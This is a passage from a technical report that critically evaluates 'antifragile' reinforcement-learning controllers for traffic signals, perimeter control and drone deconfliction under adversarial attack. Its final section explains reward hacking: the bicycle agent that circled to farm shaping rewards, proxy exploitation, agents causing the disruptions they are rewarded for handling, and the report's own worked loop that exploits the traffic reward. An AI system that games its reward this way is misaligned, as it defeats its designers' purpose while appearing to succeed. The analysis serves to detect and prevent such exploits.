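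The traffic controller keeps the wheelchair controller's emphasis on rates of change and on holding something in reserve, but it creates that reserve by stopping short instead of overshooting. It keeps the separation of time scales only loosely. Sun and colleagues connect this separation with the penalty for filling quickly, but their controller has no separate fast and slow loops. Their controller also lacks the mathematical proof of stability that Axenie and Saveriano give for theirs, a common drawback of replacing a derived control law with a trained network.

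### A reward for recovering quickly

In *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explicitly rewarded recovery. They trained agents to control traffic lights in a standard model of the Sioux Falls, South Dakota, road network. According to HEP Journals' summary of the study, *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026), the agents observe the flow and capacity of each road and adjust how long the lights stay red and green. The agents use a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action in a fixed list, whereas DDPG chooses from a continuous range.

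The simulated drivers also learn. After each day, they may change their routes and departure times in response to delays, so the lights affect both the current queues and the next day's traffic.

The reward uses a relative area index (RAI), which adds up the gap between the disrupted network's performance and its normal performance over the whole recovery, so a lower index is better. For example, ignoring scaling, a controller that loses 40, 20 and 10 points on three successive days has a total of 70, while one that loses 25 points each day has a total of 75. The first scores better despite its worse start because the index counts both the depth and duration of the loss.

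Xiang and colleagues reduced the capacity of selected roads by 25%, 50% or 75% and compared their controller with three conventional methods. Fixed-time control follows a set schedule, capacity-based control divides green time according to road capacity, and equi-saturation control makes each approach to a junction equally busy relative to its capacity. The table shows how much lower the RAI was with the trained controller.

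| Disruption | Than equi-saturation | Than capacity-based | Than fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, five-road junctions, 50% | 23.1% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| Sioux Falls, five-road junctions, 75% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 67.0% |
| Sioux Falls, three-road junctions, 75% | 49.6% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Anaheim, six-road junctions, 75% | 44.6% | 59.4% | 51.7% |

The paper reports resilience gains of 23.8–69.2% under severe conditions. These two figures, in the second and third rows, are reductions in loss compared with different controllers at different junctions.

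The losses still grew much faster than the disruptions. At the five-road junctions, the trained controller's RAI was 0.35 after a 50% cut in capacity and 4.71 after a 75% cut, so a cut one and a half times as large made the loss 13 times as large. The controller's advantage over capacity-based control shrank from 69% to 32%, while its advantage over equi-saturation control hardly changed. It did better than all three rivals at these junctions, but it isn't clearly antifragile there, even in the relative sense.

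Xiang and colleagues also tried two simpler rewards at the five-road junctions with 75% of capacity lost:

| Reward based on | RAI | Modelled days to settle |
|---|---|---|
| RAI | 4.71 | 32 |
| Total travel cost only | 5.55 | 38 |
| Time to settle only | 5.73 | 33 |

Training on the RAI produced the lowest RAI, as expected. More usefully, it didn't slow the recovery. Traffic even settled a day sooner than with the reward for settling quickly, though a one-day difference could easily be chance. A day here is a cycle of driver learning in the model, not a calendar day in a real city.

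### Why neither reward pays for gain

The RAI treats the difference in performance between the disrupted network and the normal one only as a loss to reduce, so the agent reaches its goal when the network performs as if the disruption had never happened. This reward suits a resilient controller, but it gives the agent no clear reason to aim for better than normal performance.

Sun and colleagues reward the controller for completed trips, smooth control and spare room, whether or not there is a disruption, and don't compare the result with calm conditions. The total reward can therefore rise in a surge simply because more people are travelling. If the invented district goes from 2,000 cars to 4,000, the reward for completed trips rises by a third, although each trip takes 50% longer. Sun and colleagues therefore have good reason to judge the controller by total time spent, which increases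 when trips take longer.

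## Testing the traffic controller against growing disruptions

Sun and colleagues tested their controller on simulated surges and capacity losses that grew from one episode to the next. At the largest disruptions, total time spent (TTS) was 28% to 42% lower than with Zhou and Gayah's earlier learning controller. But TTS rose faster and faster as the disruptions grew, so the new controller is fragile by the study's own measure. Most of its advantage probably comes from what it observes, and only a little from the reward for keeping spare room. The study lacks the control tests that could show whether disruptions improved the policy.

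### The schedule

The main experiment consists of 25 runs, because training involves chance and a single good result could be luck. Each run trains a new policy for 75 episodes. Conditions are normal for the first 50 episodes, and the disruption grows with each of the last 25.

The experiment has two versions. In the demand version, the number of extra vehicles heading for the city centre grows to as many as 12,000. In the supply version, the centre loses capacity, up to a reduction coefficient of 0.3. If the coefficient works as it does in Sun and colleagues' proof for road networks, a value of 0.3 means the centre completes trips 30% more slowly at every level of traffic.

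The policy is tested at each new level of disruption before training on it. At the level 10 test, for example, it has trained on levels 1 to 9 but not on level 10. This stops a policy from scoring well by memorising a particular disruption. Because training continues between tests, the 25 scores describe a changing policy, which has had 24 more episodes of practice at level 25 than at level 1.

The road network's MFDs derive from road detector data collected in Yokohama. The third hour of each episode has much less traffic than the first two, which gives the network time to clear, but a gridlocked network can't clear however light the new traffic is.

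### The rivals

The main comparison is with Zhou and Gayah's controller, which uses the same kind of learning algorithm as the new controller but has the older observations and a reward that counts only completed trips.

The other method used for comparison is model predictive control (MPC), which relies on a mathematical model of the traffic instead of learning by trial and error. It predicts what would happen over the next few steps under different boundary settings, picks the best sequence of settings, and applies only the first. Then it measures the traffic and plans again. Nikolas Geroliminis and colleagues applied MPC to perimeter control in 2013.

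MPC depends on its model. The invented district from earlier sections completes 6 trips per second when it holds 4,000 cars. If the model left out a 30% capacity loss, MPC would let in 6 cars per second and predict that the number would stay at 4,000. The district would complete only 4.2 trips per second, so after three minutes it would hold 324 more cars than predicted. MPC would update its car count at the next step, but it would still overestimate how fast cars leave.

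Sun and colleagues therefore tested MPC both with and without state estimation. An estimator compares predictions with measurements and uses the difference to correct the controller's estimate of the traffic state. This makes MPC a much fairer baseline when conditions change.

### Results at the largest disruptions

The table gives the new controller's results. The last row comes from a separate test in which the controller had only measurements a city could realistically collect.

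| | Demand surge | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest disruption | 12,000 extra vehicles | coefficient of 0.3 |
| TTS compared with the earlier learner | 27.6% lower | 41.9% lower |
| Skewness of TTS | +0.43 | +0.54 |
| TTS compared with the earlier learner, limited observations | 8.4% lower | 25.8% lower |

Much of the 41.9%, which looks like the strongest result, comes from the earlier learner's poor performance. Its network had gridlocked by that stage of the supply test. Cars in a gridlocked network keep adding to TTS until the simulation ends, so the percentage depends partly on how long the simulation runs. If one network is stuck with 15,000 cars and another has emptied, an extra hour of simulation adds 15,000 vehicle-hours to the first network's TTS and almost nothing to the second's.

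MPC with state estimation is a better baseline here. It uses no reinforcement learning, yet its TTS at the supply peak was 31.6% lower than the earlier learner's, about three-quarters of the reduction the new controller achieved. If the earlier learner's TTS is set at 100, MPC's is 68.4 and the new controller's is 58.1. The new controller's TTS was thus about 15% lower than MPC's, which is still a substantial advantage.

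Whether a controller counts as relatively antifragile also depends on which controller it is compared with. As disruptions grow, any controller that keeps traffic moving will outperform one heading for gridlock by a widening margin, even if its own losses are accelerating.

In an earlier version of the study, Sun and colleagues tested a smaller disruption and found a smaller advantage. They increased the peak in traffic from the outer region to the centre by 1.8% per episode, starting from 15,000 trips, which adds about 8,400 trips after 25 episodes. At that point, the new controller's TTS was 9.3% lower than the earlier learner's, about a third of the advantage in the later test with 12,000 extra vehicles. The controller also changed between the two versions, so the larger surge may not account for the whole difference.

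### The skewness stays positive

Sun and colleagues treat positive skewness as a sign of fragility, and their controller's scores are +0.43 for demand and +0.54 for supply. For comparison, a quantity that rises with the square of the step number over 25 equal steps has a skewness of about 0.61, and one that rises in a straight line has a skewness of 0. Both of the controller's scores are closer to 0.61, particularly the one for supply.

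The paper gives the supply figure as 0.54 in its results section but 0.46 in its conclusion. Both are positive, so the controller is fragile either way. However, the discrepancy matters when comparing it with other controllers, because the differences between controllers can be smaller than 0.08. In the earlier version's demand test, for example, the new controller scored 0.29 and the earlier learner 0.32.

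That earlier test shows that skewness can be a poor measure of the size of a loss. A gap of 0.03 in skewness accompanied a 9.3% difference in TTS at the peak. Both with no control and with MPC, skewness rose quickly to about 1, then stopped rising because the network had gridlocked.

The paper responds to the positive scores by arguing that full antifragility may be unattainable on roads, because Sun and colleagues proved that road networks are fragile. It therefore claims only that its controller is less fragile than its rivals.

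This position is reasonable and fits the earlier calculation, in which even an ideally run district lost four times as much time to waiting when the surge doubled. It doesn't fit the paper's subtitle, "Anticipating and Gaining from Disruptions", since a smaller loss isn't a gain. Sun and colleagues were more exact in the abstract of the first version, posted in February 2024, where they claimed "increasingly superior performance under growing disruptions" compared with two rivals.

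The demand test could hardly have shown an absolute gain anyway, because TTS adds up the time every vehicle spends on the road. If 12,000 extra cars each spent 15 minutes there, they would add 3,000 vehicle-hours even without congestion. Time per completed trip would be a fairer comparison between a surge and a normal day. The supply test doesn't have this problem because the number of people who want to travel stays the same.

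### Disruptions of random size

Real disruptions don't grow in regular steps, so Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with disruptions of random sizes. According to the earlier version, they drew 25 multipliers from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and multiplied each level of disruption by one of them. A surge of 8,000 cars would typically become one of between 6,800 and 9,200.

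The list of multipliers shifted by one place with each new run, so after 25 runs every level of disruption had been paired with every multiplier exactly once. Otherwise, one level might by chance have been paired mostly with large multipliers and looked harder than the next.

In the earlier version, randomness hardly changed the new controller's advantage. With randomness, its TTS at the demand peak was 9.2% lower than the earlier learner's, compared with 9.3% without, and its skewness was 0.28 instead of 0.29. In the later version, the gridlock effect described in the section on measures made the earlier learner appear to improve at the supply peak.

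These runs also come close to a Jensen test, although the paper doesn't use them as one. At each level, they compare the average result under disruptions of mixed sizes with the result under a disruption of the middle size. If the controller gained from variability, mixed sizes would give a lower average TTS. In the earlier version's tests with a constant level of demand disruption, the average curves were largely the same with and without randomness, which suggests little or no gain from variability of this size. But the policies were still learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate how a fixed policy responds.

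### Less information, other algorithms and Zurich

With only realistic measurements, the new controller's advantage over the earlier learner shrank from 27.6% to 8.4% at the demand peak and from 41.9% to 25.8% at the supply peak.

The limited-observation figures are probably the better guide to what a city could expect. Performance falls so much when information is removed that the controller's success seems to depend heavily on having it. With limited observation, the controller's 25.8% at the supply peak is also below the 31.6% that MPC with state estimation achieved in the main experiment. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that MPC would do better under the same limits, but a city would want to see the two compared that way before choosing the learning controller.

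Sun and colleagues also tried three other learning algorithms in addition to DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier:

- **TD3** trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate some actions.
- **SAC** rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so that it goes on exploring.
- **PPO** limits how much the policy can change in one update. It learns from recent experience instead of storing old records in a replay buffer.

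Such a comparison can show whether a result depends on the quirks of one algorithm, but finding which part of the design produces the advantage requires changing the observations or the reward while keeping the algorithm the same.

The Zurich simulation tests whether the controller can also handle erratic demand. In the main simulations, normal demand follows a smooth, bell-shaped curve, which suits a controller that relies on rates of change. The Zurich demand data are more erratic, which is the reason for the ten-step window mentioned earlier. If each step lasts three minutes, as in the main simulations, that window covers half an hour. When a surge that builds up in 15 minutes reached its peak, half the data in the window would still be from before it began.

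Using demand from a real city makes the test more realistic, but the streets, signals and drivers are still simulated.

### Where the improvement comes from

The redundancy term rewards the controller for keeping spare room in a region, and it is the part of the design most closely tied to Taleb's ideas. Sun and colleagues tested its contribution by setting its weights to zero. At the supply peak, including the term reduced TTS by about 3%, from 7.84×10⁷ to 7.59×10⁷ vehicle-seconds.

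The earlier learner's TTS can be worked out from the 41.9% figure:

7.59×10⁷ / (1 − 0.419) = about 13.1×10⁷

Without the redundancy term, the new controller would therefore still have been about 40% better than the earlier learner. This assumes that the table with the 7.59×10⁷ and the figure with the 41.9% describe runs with the same disruption and averaging.

In more familiar units, drivers spent a total of about 36,300 hours on the road under the earlier learner and about 21,100 under the new controller during the three simulated hours. The redundancy term accounts for roughly 700 of the 15,200 hours saved, or 5%. Every run trains a new policy, so some of those 700 hours could be due to chance.

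Arranging the results by observations and reward shows what is missing. TTS is in units of 10⁷ vehicle-seconds.

| Observations | Without redundancy term | With redundancy term |
|---|---|---|
| Car counts and average demand | about 13.1 (calculated) | not tested |
| Car counts, their changes and completion rates | 7.84 | 7.59 |

Most of the improvement appears between the two rows of the left-hand column, where the observations change. The rows also differ in the damping penalty, which the new controller keeps even without the redundancy term, but that penalty is probably too small to explain a 40% difference.

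The redundancy term was not tested with poor observations, so the 5% is only what it adds once the better observations are in place. The term might help a controller with poor observations much more, because that controller has no other warning that a region is filling up.

The new observations should help when roads lose capacity because they include the trip completion rate. With 3,000 cars, the invented district normally completes about 1,010 trips in three minutes, but after a 30% loss of capacity it completes about 710. The older controller observes 3,000 cars and the usual demand in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The new one observes the drop in completed trips, so it has evidence of the loss within one step.

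The two versions of the study fit this explanation. In the earlier version, the controller observed car counts and their changes but not completion rates, and its advantage over the earlier learner was smaller for lost capacity than for surges. After 15 episodes of growing disruption, Sun and colleagues report a TTS of 6.2×10⁷ against the earlier learner's 6.7×10⁷ in the demand test (about 7% lower), and 7.3×10⁷ against 7.7×10⁷ in the supply test (about 5% lower). In the later version, which adds completion rates, the advantage is larger for lost capacity than for surges. The disruptions also changed between versions, and the later supply test includes a rival whose traffic gridlocked, so this evidence is only suggestive.

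### Repeating a disruption of the same size

The earlier version also comes closest to a test of improvement over time. After 50 normal episodes, Sun and colleagues ran 25 episodes with a constant disruption, which in the demand test was about 3,750 extra trips to the centre. They call improvement under repeated disruptions of similar size "proto-antifragility" and a damped rise in losses as disruptions grow "progressive antifragility".

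TTS jumped when the surges began and then fell as both learning controllers adapted. With disruptions of fixed size, the new controller did 4.2% better than the earlier learner under extra demand and 3.0% better under lost capacity. With disruptions of random size, it did 3.9% better under extra demand and 3.5% better under lost capacity.

Both learners improved, which suggests that the improvement comes from continued learning rather than anything specific to the antifragile design. Almost any learner should improve as it keeps practising in conditions that are new to it. The paper compares this property to adaptiveness. The new controller was also ahead of the earlier learner before the surges began, so its lead doesn't come entirely from handling disruptions better.

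When the growing surges reached about the same size as the constant ones, the new controller led the earlier learner by 5.2%, compared with 4.2% in the constant test. They draw a stronger conclusion from this wider lead, which they take as a sign that the new controller learns faster when disruptions grow. But the lead could also have widened because the earlier learner coped worse with growing surges.

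### The missing control tests

None of the tests includes a frozen policy, and the learning rates are high enough for this to matter. With the earlier version's settings, and assuming one learning-rate reduction per episode, the networks still learn at 28% of their initial rate when the disruptions begin and at 15% when they end. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to resolve the conflict between the actor's and critic's learning rates in the paper, because those rates determine how much the policy changes during the test.

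The before-and-after test described earlier would fit this schedule easily. Researchers could copy the policy after episode 50, freeze one copy, and train another for 25 more episodes in normal traffic. They could then run both copies at the largest disruption, along with the policy trained on the growing disruptions. If all three had about the same TTS, the policy would already have been able to handle that disruption by episode 50, and training on the growing disruptions would not have helped.

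Running the frozen copy at all 25 levels would also give a skewness that learning during the test can't affect.

The study also lacks a baseline with the same observations as the new controller. The version without the redundancy term is close to one, but a better test would give Zhou and Gayah's controller the new observations and change nothing else. If its TTS at the supply peak fell from about 13.1×10⁷ to about 7.8×10⁷, the observations would explain nearly all of the new controller's advantage. A city might then get most of the benefit by adding better traffic sensors to an existing controller. A smaller fall would mean that the damping penalty or some other difference matters more than it seems to.

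Finally, the disruptions grow until episode 75, when the experiment ends without a return to normal traffic. After 25 episodes of surges, the policy may have learned to hold cars back too readily, which would delay drivers on ordinary days. Testing it in normal traffic against the copy trained without disruptions would show whether this had happened. If the disrupted policy did better, that would be the first evidence in this study that disruption had improved the controller.

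Bringing the disruptions back down through the same 25 levels would take little extra work and yield more information from the same set-up. The policy would then face each level twice, once before and once after the worst disruption. A lower TTS at level 10 on the way down than on the way up would show that the policy had improved in between, but showing that the disruptions caused the improvement would still require a comparison with the calm-trained copy.

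## Switching between trained policies during an attack

A controller can also adapt without further training by switching to another policy it already has. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) designed a drone that does this when an attacker falsifies its observations, and they offered a proof that the drone is antifragile. The proof fails, and what survives of it would show only that the harm from an attack is limited, not that the drone benefits from being attacked. In simulation the drone outperformed several alternatives, but Panda and Guo did not compare it with the most obvious one, a drone that always uses the best of the same policies.

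### Five policies for one drone

The drone has to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. Its action sets how strongly obstacles repel it, how strongly the destination attracts it, and which way it turns. A formula adapted from fluid flow then bends its path around each obstacle, as water bends around a rock.

Panda and Guo trained one ordinary policy with DDPG and four more against adversaries, using

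action = (1 − α) × the policy's choice + α × the adversary's choice

with α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the policy wants to turn 40 degrees right and the adversary 60 degrees left, the drone turns 30 degrees right when α is 0.1 and flies straight on when α is 0.4. They planned to stop raising α once a trained policy's rewards were almost as unpredictable as those it earned while exploring at random. An earlier study, *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*, used a similar adversarial method and reported more conflict-free paths than existing methods. The new element here is the choice among several policies.

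Anyone reproducing the training should check the reward. As printed, the penalty for planning a point inside an obstacle is a positive number between 0 and 1, so it would reward the drone for going there. Panda and colleagues print the same term with a minus sign in the companion study on curriculum training, but the penalty there is zero at the obstacle's centre and largest at its edge. Both formulas probably contain printing mistakes.

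### What counts as success

To choose well, the drone needs evidence of which policy copes best. Panda and Guo don't use flight rewards for this. They calculate a success probability for each policy:

1. Take normal observations and alter them to do as much harm as possible, up to a strength ε. The observations are standardised, so ε = 2.5 lets each reading move by up to 2.5 standard deviations.
2. Collect the ordinary policy's value estimates for the unaltered observations, and each policy's estimates for the altered ones.
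3. Measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of estimates. This is the policy's shift, d.
4. Set the success probability to c × (smallest shift in the set) / d, where c is a constant.

With c = 0.9, policies with shifts of 2, 3 and 6 would get success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

A policy therefore scores best when its estimates match the ordinary policy's estimates from calm conditions. Any difference counts against it, even a higher estimate, so the drone cannot select a policy for doing better under attack.

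The shift may also misrepresent how well a policy flies, because each policy has its own critic. In the companion study, the estimates of a critic trained against an adversary changed about 12 times as much as the ordinary critic's for the same change in observations, and such a sensitive critic can make a good policy look bad. The choice of measure also matters. Panda and Guo found the smallest shift with α = 0.3 at most attack strengths, while Panda and colleagues, who compared temporal-difference errors instead of values, preferred α = 0.1.

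Step 2 also has a practical problem, because it needs the true observations and a drone under attack has only the false ones. Panda and Guo describe the shifts as online estimates, but the algorithm in their paper draws each success or failure from probabilities calculated with attacks they generated themselves. They don't explain how a drone would measure the shift caused by someone else's attack.

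### Discounted Thompson sampling, round by round

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. For each choice, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for every option and picks the option with the highest draw. It usually picks options with good records, but sometimes a little-tried option gets the highest draw and is tried again.

The sampler keeps a count of successes, S, and failures, F, for each policy. It draws each success rate from a Beta(S + a, F + b) distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has an average of (S + a) / (S + a + F + b). The constants a and b stand for what the sampler assumes before it has any evidence. After each round, with r = 1 for a success and r = 0 for a failure, it updates the counts:

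- For the chosen policy, S becomes yS + r and F becomes yF + (1 − r).
- For every other policy, S becomes yS and F becomes yF.

The discount y makes old results fade. Panda and Guo set it to 0.8. Here are three invented rounds with two policies and a = b = 1:

| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Choice and result | A's S and F afterwards | B's S and F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | A succeeds | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
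| 2 | 0.71 | 0.44 | A fails | 0.8, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.77 | B succeeds | 0.64, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

In round 4, A's draw comes from Beta(1.64, 1.8), which has a mean of 0.48, and B's comes from Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67. B's draw is now more likely to be the higher one, though A's will still be higher some of the time.

Discounting helps when the attack changes. Suppose A has succeeded 100 times in a row and then starts to fail every time. Without discounting, it takes 100 failures to balance those successes. With y = 0.8, the failures outweigh the successes after only four failures.

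The drawback is that the sampler has a very short memory. The counts for all the policies combined never total more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the drone flies. Suppose the sampler has picked the better of two policies, always successfully, for so long that the other's counts have decayed to zero. It then draws from Beta(6, 1) for the better policy and Beta(1, 1) for the worse one, and still picks the worse policy one time in seven.

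### The simulated attacks

The June 2025 version of the study reports tests over 100 flights with four moving obstacles, although the policies had trained with only one. The first kind of attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for harmful observations as the curriculum training did, but in 50 steps instead of ten. The second, a spoofing attack, adds a random error between 0.04 and 0.06 to the drone's position at every step. This attack is mild if the errors don't accumulate, since the route is about 12.8 units long and the protected zone around the drone has a radius of 1.5.

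The baselines were the ordinary policy and three methods meant to make a policy robust. In PR-MDP, an adversary has a certain probability of replacing the policy's action with its own. NR-MDP blends the adversary's action with the policy's, much as in Panda and Guo's own set. The third method trains the policy on altered observations with ε = 1.

Panda and Guo report an average reward improvement of 50% under PGD, with around 5% more conflict-free flights than the policy trained on altered observations and around 10% more than PR-MDP. The switching drone also earned higher rewards than the alternatives under spoofing, but they don't give a percentage.

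The 50% is hard to interpret because the reward contains negative terms. A change from −20 to −10 is a 50% improvement, but if every flight also earned a fixed bonus of 100, the same change would be from 80 to 90, or 12.5%. Panda and Guo present the higher reward as a sign of shorter paths but don't give the path lengths.

The safety advantage could be due to chance. If 85 of 100 flights were free of conflicts with one method and 80 with another, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 flights, as large as the difference. Panda and Guo say that switching was marginally better overall than training on altered observations, but that the number of conflicts varied less with that training.

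I would not read even the clear wins as evidence for switching, because of the missing rival.

 

The policy trained with α = 0.3 had the highest success probability from ε = 1.5 to 2.5. Panda and Guo report conflict-free flights at ε = 2.0 and 2.5, so a drone that always used this policy might have done just as well. They compared the switching drone with the ordinary policy, but not with the other four policies in the set. They also tried other ways of choosing between policies, including Thompson sampling without the discount, and found no significant difference in overall reward, although the drone flew more safely with the discounted version.

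A fairer test of switching would change the attack's strength during a flight, across the point near ε = 1.0 where α = 0.2 was briefly the best choice. It would then compare the switching drone with each of the five policies flown alone.

### The theorem about endless improvement

Panda and Guo call a system antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, because it uses the variation to choose better policies. Their narrower theorem assumes that the attack stays constant for long stretches or changes slowly, and concludes that the rate at which expected reward improves has a positive limit as time goes to infinity.

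A bounded reward cannot keep rising at a rate that settles above zero. If the rate settles at 0.1 per round, the reward rises by 100 every 1,000 rounds and eventually passes any ceiling. The drone's reward is bounded because a flight lasts at most 500 steps and the reward for each step is limited.

The proof starts from an assumption that ties reward to the shift d:

reward under attack ≥ calm reward − L × d

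where L is a constant and the calm reward is what the ordinary policy earns without an attack. The right-hand side is a floor. Panda and Guo argue that the sampler learns to pick policies with smaller shifts, so the floor rises. They then differentiate both sides and conclude that the reward must rise at least as fast as the floor.

That step is invalid. A reward that stays at 90 remains above a floor that rises from 60 to 80, but it doesn't improve. The floor also can't keep rising because, according to the proof, d approaches the smallest shift in the set and can't fall below it.

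According to an earlier theorem in the paper, the probability of choosing the best policy tends to 1 while the attack stays the same. This doesn't hold with a fixed discount of 0.8, as the one draw in seven shows. The proof's bound on the chance of a wrong choice depends on the discount and the gap between the policies but not on time, so it never tightens. Without discounting, ordinary Thompson sampling would converge on the policy with the highest success probability if the attack never changed.

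Even then, the "best" policy would be the one with the smallest shift, which may not earn the highest reward. Suppose the calm reward is 100 and L is 10. Under the assumption, a policy with a shift of 2 could earn between 80 and 120, and one with a shift of 3 between 70 and 130, so the second might well fly better.

The remaining claim is fairly modest. The sampler tends to favour policies whose value estimates the attack disturbs least. If the assumption about L is right, using such a policy limits how far reward can fall below its level without an attack.

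### Recovering from an attack without gaining from it

Suppose the drone scores 100 without an attack. An attack cuts its score to 60, and switching policies raises it to 85. That improvement during the attack is enough to meet Panda and Guo's definition, but the drone is still 15 points worse off than it would be without the attack. The 25 points it recovered are the value of switching in time, which an earlier section distinguished from gain.

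Panda and Guo discuss no attack-free test score for the switching drone, so their results could at most support a relative claim.

The drone could still gain in the second sense, by handling an attack better when it recurs. But its five policies are frozen, so anything it learns has to be stored in the sampler's counts, where a result keeps only about 1% of its original weight after 20 more rounds. If the same attack returned then, the drone would have to find the right policy almost from scratch. A sampler that kept a separate record for each type of attack could do better, but it would need a way to tell the types apart.

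The word "antifragile" appears in the title under which Panda and Guo posted the study on 26 June 2025. A later title omits it.

### When to switch and when to retrain

Switching is quick and can't erase what a policy has learned, because it doesn't change any of the networks. Retraining through the curriculum adaptation took 2.35 hours, which is longer than many attacks are likely to last.

How long an attack must last for retraining to beat switching depends on how good the existing set of policies is. Suppose a fleet under attack scores 60 points per hour with its current policy, 80 with the best policy in its set, and 90 with a policy retrained for 2.35 hours. Compared with switching, retraining loses 20 points an hour until the new policy is ready and gains 10 an hour afterwards, so switching is better for any attack shorter than about 7 hours. An operator with a spare computer can do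 both by switching at once and adding the retrained policy to the set when it is ready.

Switching is also better when attacks alternate between types the set already covers, because retraining for one type could weaken the policy against another.

Switching fails when no policy in the set suits the attack. Panda and Guo acknowledge that at least one policy must have a relatively small shift under the new attack, but their success signal can't show when this condition is broken because it only compares the policies with one another. If c is 0.9, shifts of 2 and 4 give success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, and so do shifts of 20 and 40. The sampler would favor the first policy just as strongly in the second case, even though the attack badly disrupts every policy. Recording the smallest shift as well as the ratios would at least expose the problem.

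This could easily happen with the drone's set. Its four robust policies were all trained against an adversary that interferes with actions, and they differ only in how much control that adversary had. A false satellite signal corrupts observations instead. In the companion study's test with a constant false position, NR-MDP, the compared method most like these four, failed almost every mission, and the ordinary policy had only limited success. Switching between two policies like those would not have saved the drone, but the curriculum training did.

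## Checking whether the agent exploits disruptions

An agent can earn a high reward under disruption without improving traffic. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. An agent trained with disruptions can do this in at least three ways. It can collect a shaping reward repeatedly, improve a proxy for the goal while harming the goal itself, or cause the disruptions it is rewarded for handling.

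Researchers have observed the first with a bicycle-riding agent and the second with simulated cars on a motorway. The third has so far only been derived in theory for traffic control, although agents in toy experiments have learned to change their own future conditions. Sun and colleagues report none of these in their perimeter controller, but its reward formula, as printed, leaves a little room for the first.

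### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point from every round trip. It can repeat this indefinitely, and after 100 round trips it has earned as many points as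 the goal gives.

The cure is to take the 3 points away again when the agent steps back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for each move from s to s′ of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in. With discounting, the total over an endless run is

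F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every later potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. The total bonus therefore depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's value from that state by the same amount. A policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the traffic study's 60 steps, the final potential Φ(s_T) has a weight of only 0.2%. A designer can remove the term by setting the final potential to zero.

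Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of bonus may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus that breaks the rule isn't necessarily exploitable in a particular system. The rule also doesn't cover how good the original reward is or what a network will learn in limited training.

### A loop that pays the traffic controller

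The following calculation is this report's own analysis of the printed reward formula, not a result from Sun and colleagues. It covers the first part of their redundancy term, which multiplies the slope of the MFD by the direction in which the number of cars is changing. This product does not depend on how many cars enter or leave in a step.

Suppose the district is on a straight stretch of the congested side, where the slope is −m. It gains 400 cars in one step and then loses 100 in each of the next four, so it ends with as many cars as it had at the start.

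| Step | Change in cars | Slope × direction | Slope × change in cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +400 | −m | −400m |
| 2 | −100 | +m | +100m |
| 3 | −100 | +m | +100m |
| 4 | −100 | +m | +100m |
| 5 | −100 | +m | +100m |
| Total | 0 | +3m | 0 |

The agent gets a net reward of three slope units because it receives one penalty for filling and four rewards for emptying. If the formula used the change in cars, as in the last column, the loop's net reward would be zero. Discounting at 0.9 reduces the net reward from 3 units to about 2.1. On the uncongested side, the loop that yields a net reward runs the other way, with several small steps of filling followed by one large step of emptying.

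The table leaves out the weight of 0.01 and assumes that the factor f, which concentrates the term near the critical accumulation, stays constant. The second part of the redundancy term is zero here because the slope never changes. In the invented district the curve bends and f varies, so the sums are more complicated. Each pass through a repeated loop from 5,200 cars to 5,600 and back earns about 0.033 from both parts of the term combined. On the same scale, completed trips earn about 4.38 over the loop's five steps.

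The profit is therefore under 1% of the reward, and a controller could easily gain more by using the boundary in other ways. Holding the district at 5,200 cars would earn 4.55 from trips alone. The loop is attractive only compared with holding the district steady at about 5,400 cars, its average over the loop, where trips earn 4.39. The loop would be a controller's best option only if the controller could not drain the district or had not learned to.

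The damping penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in the controls, also limits the loop. To go from losing 100 cars per step to gaining 400, the controller has to let in nearly 3 more cars per second. If 4 cars per second are waiting to cross, that takes a large swing in the control setting, and each loop incurs about 0.24 in penalties, far more than the reward it gains. If 8 per second are waiting, the same change in flow needs only half the swing. Because the penalty grows with the sixth power of the swing, it falls to about 0.004. The penalty therefore limits the loop least during a large surge, when many cars are waiting.

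The weight also has to stay small. With weights 100 times larger, the loop would earn about 1.5 per step, compared with 1 for running the district at its critical accumulation, so the agent would earn more by looping in heavy congestion than by controlling traffic ideally. Sun and colleagues got worse results with weights that large than with no redundancy term. Looping could explain this, but they report none, and an oversized bonus can harm a policy in other ways.

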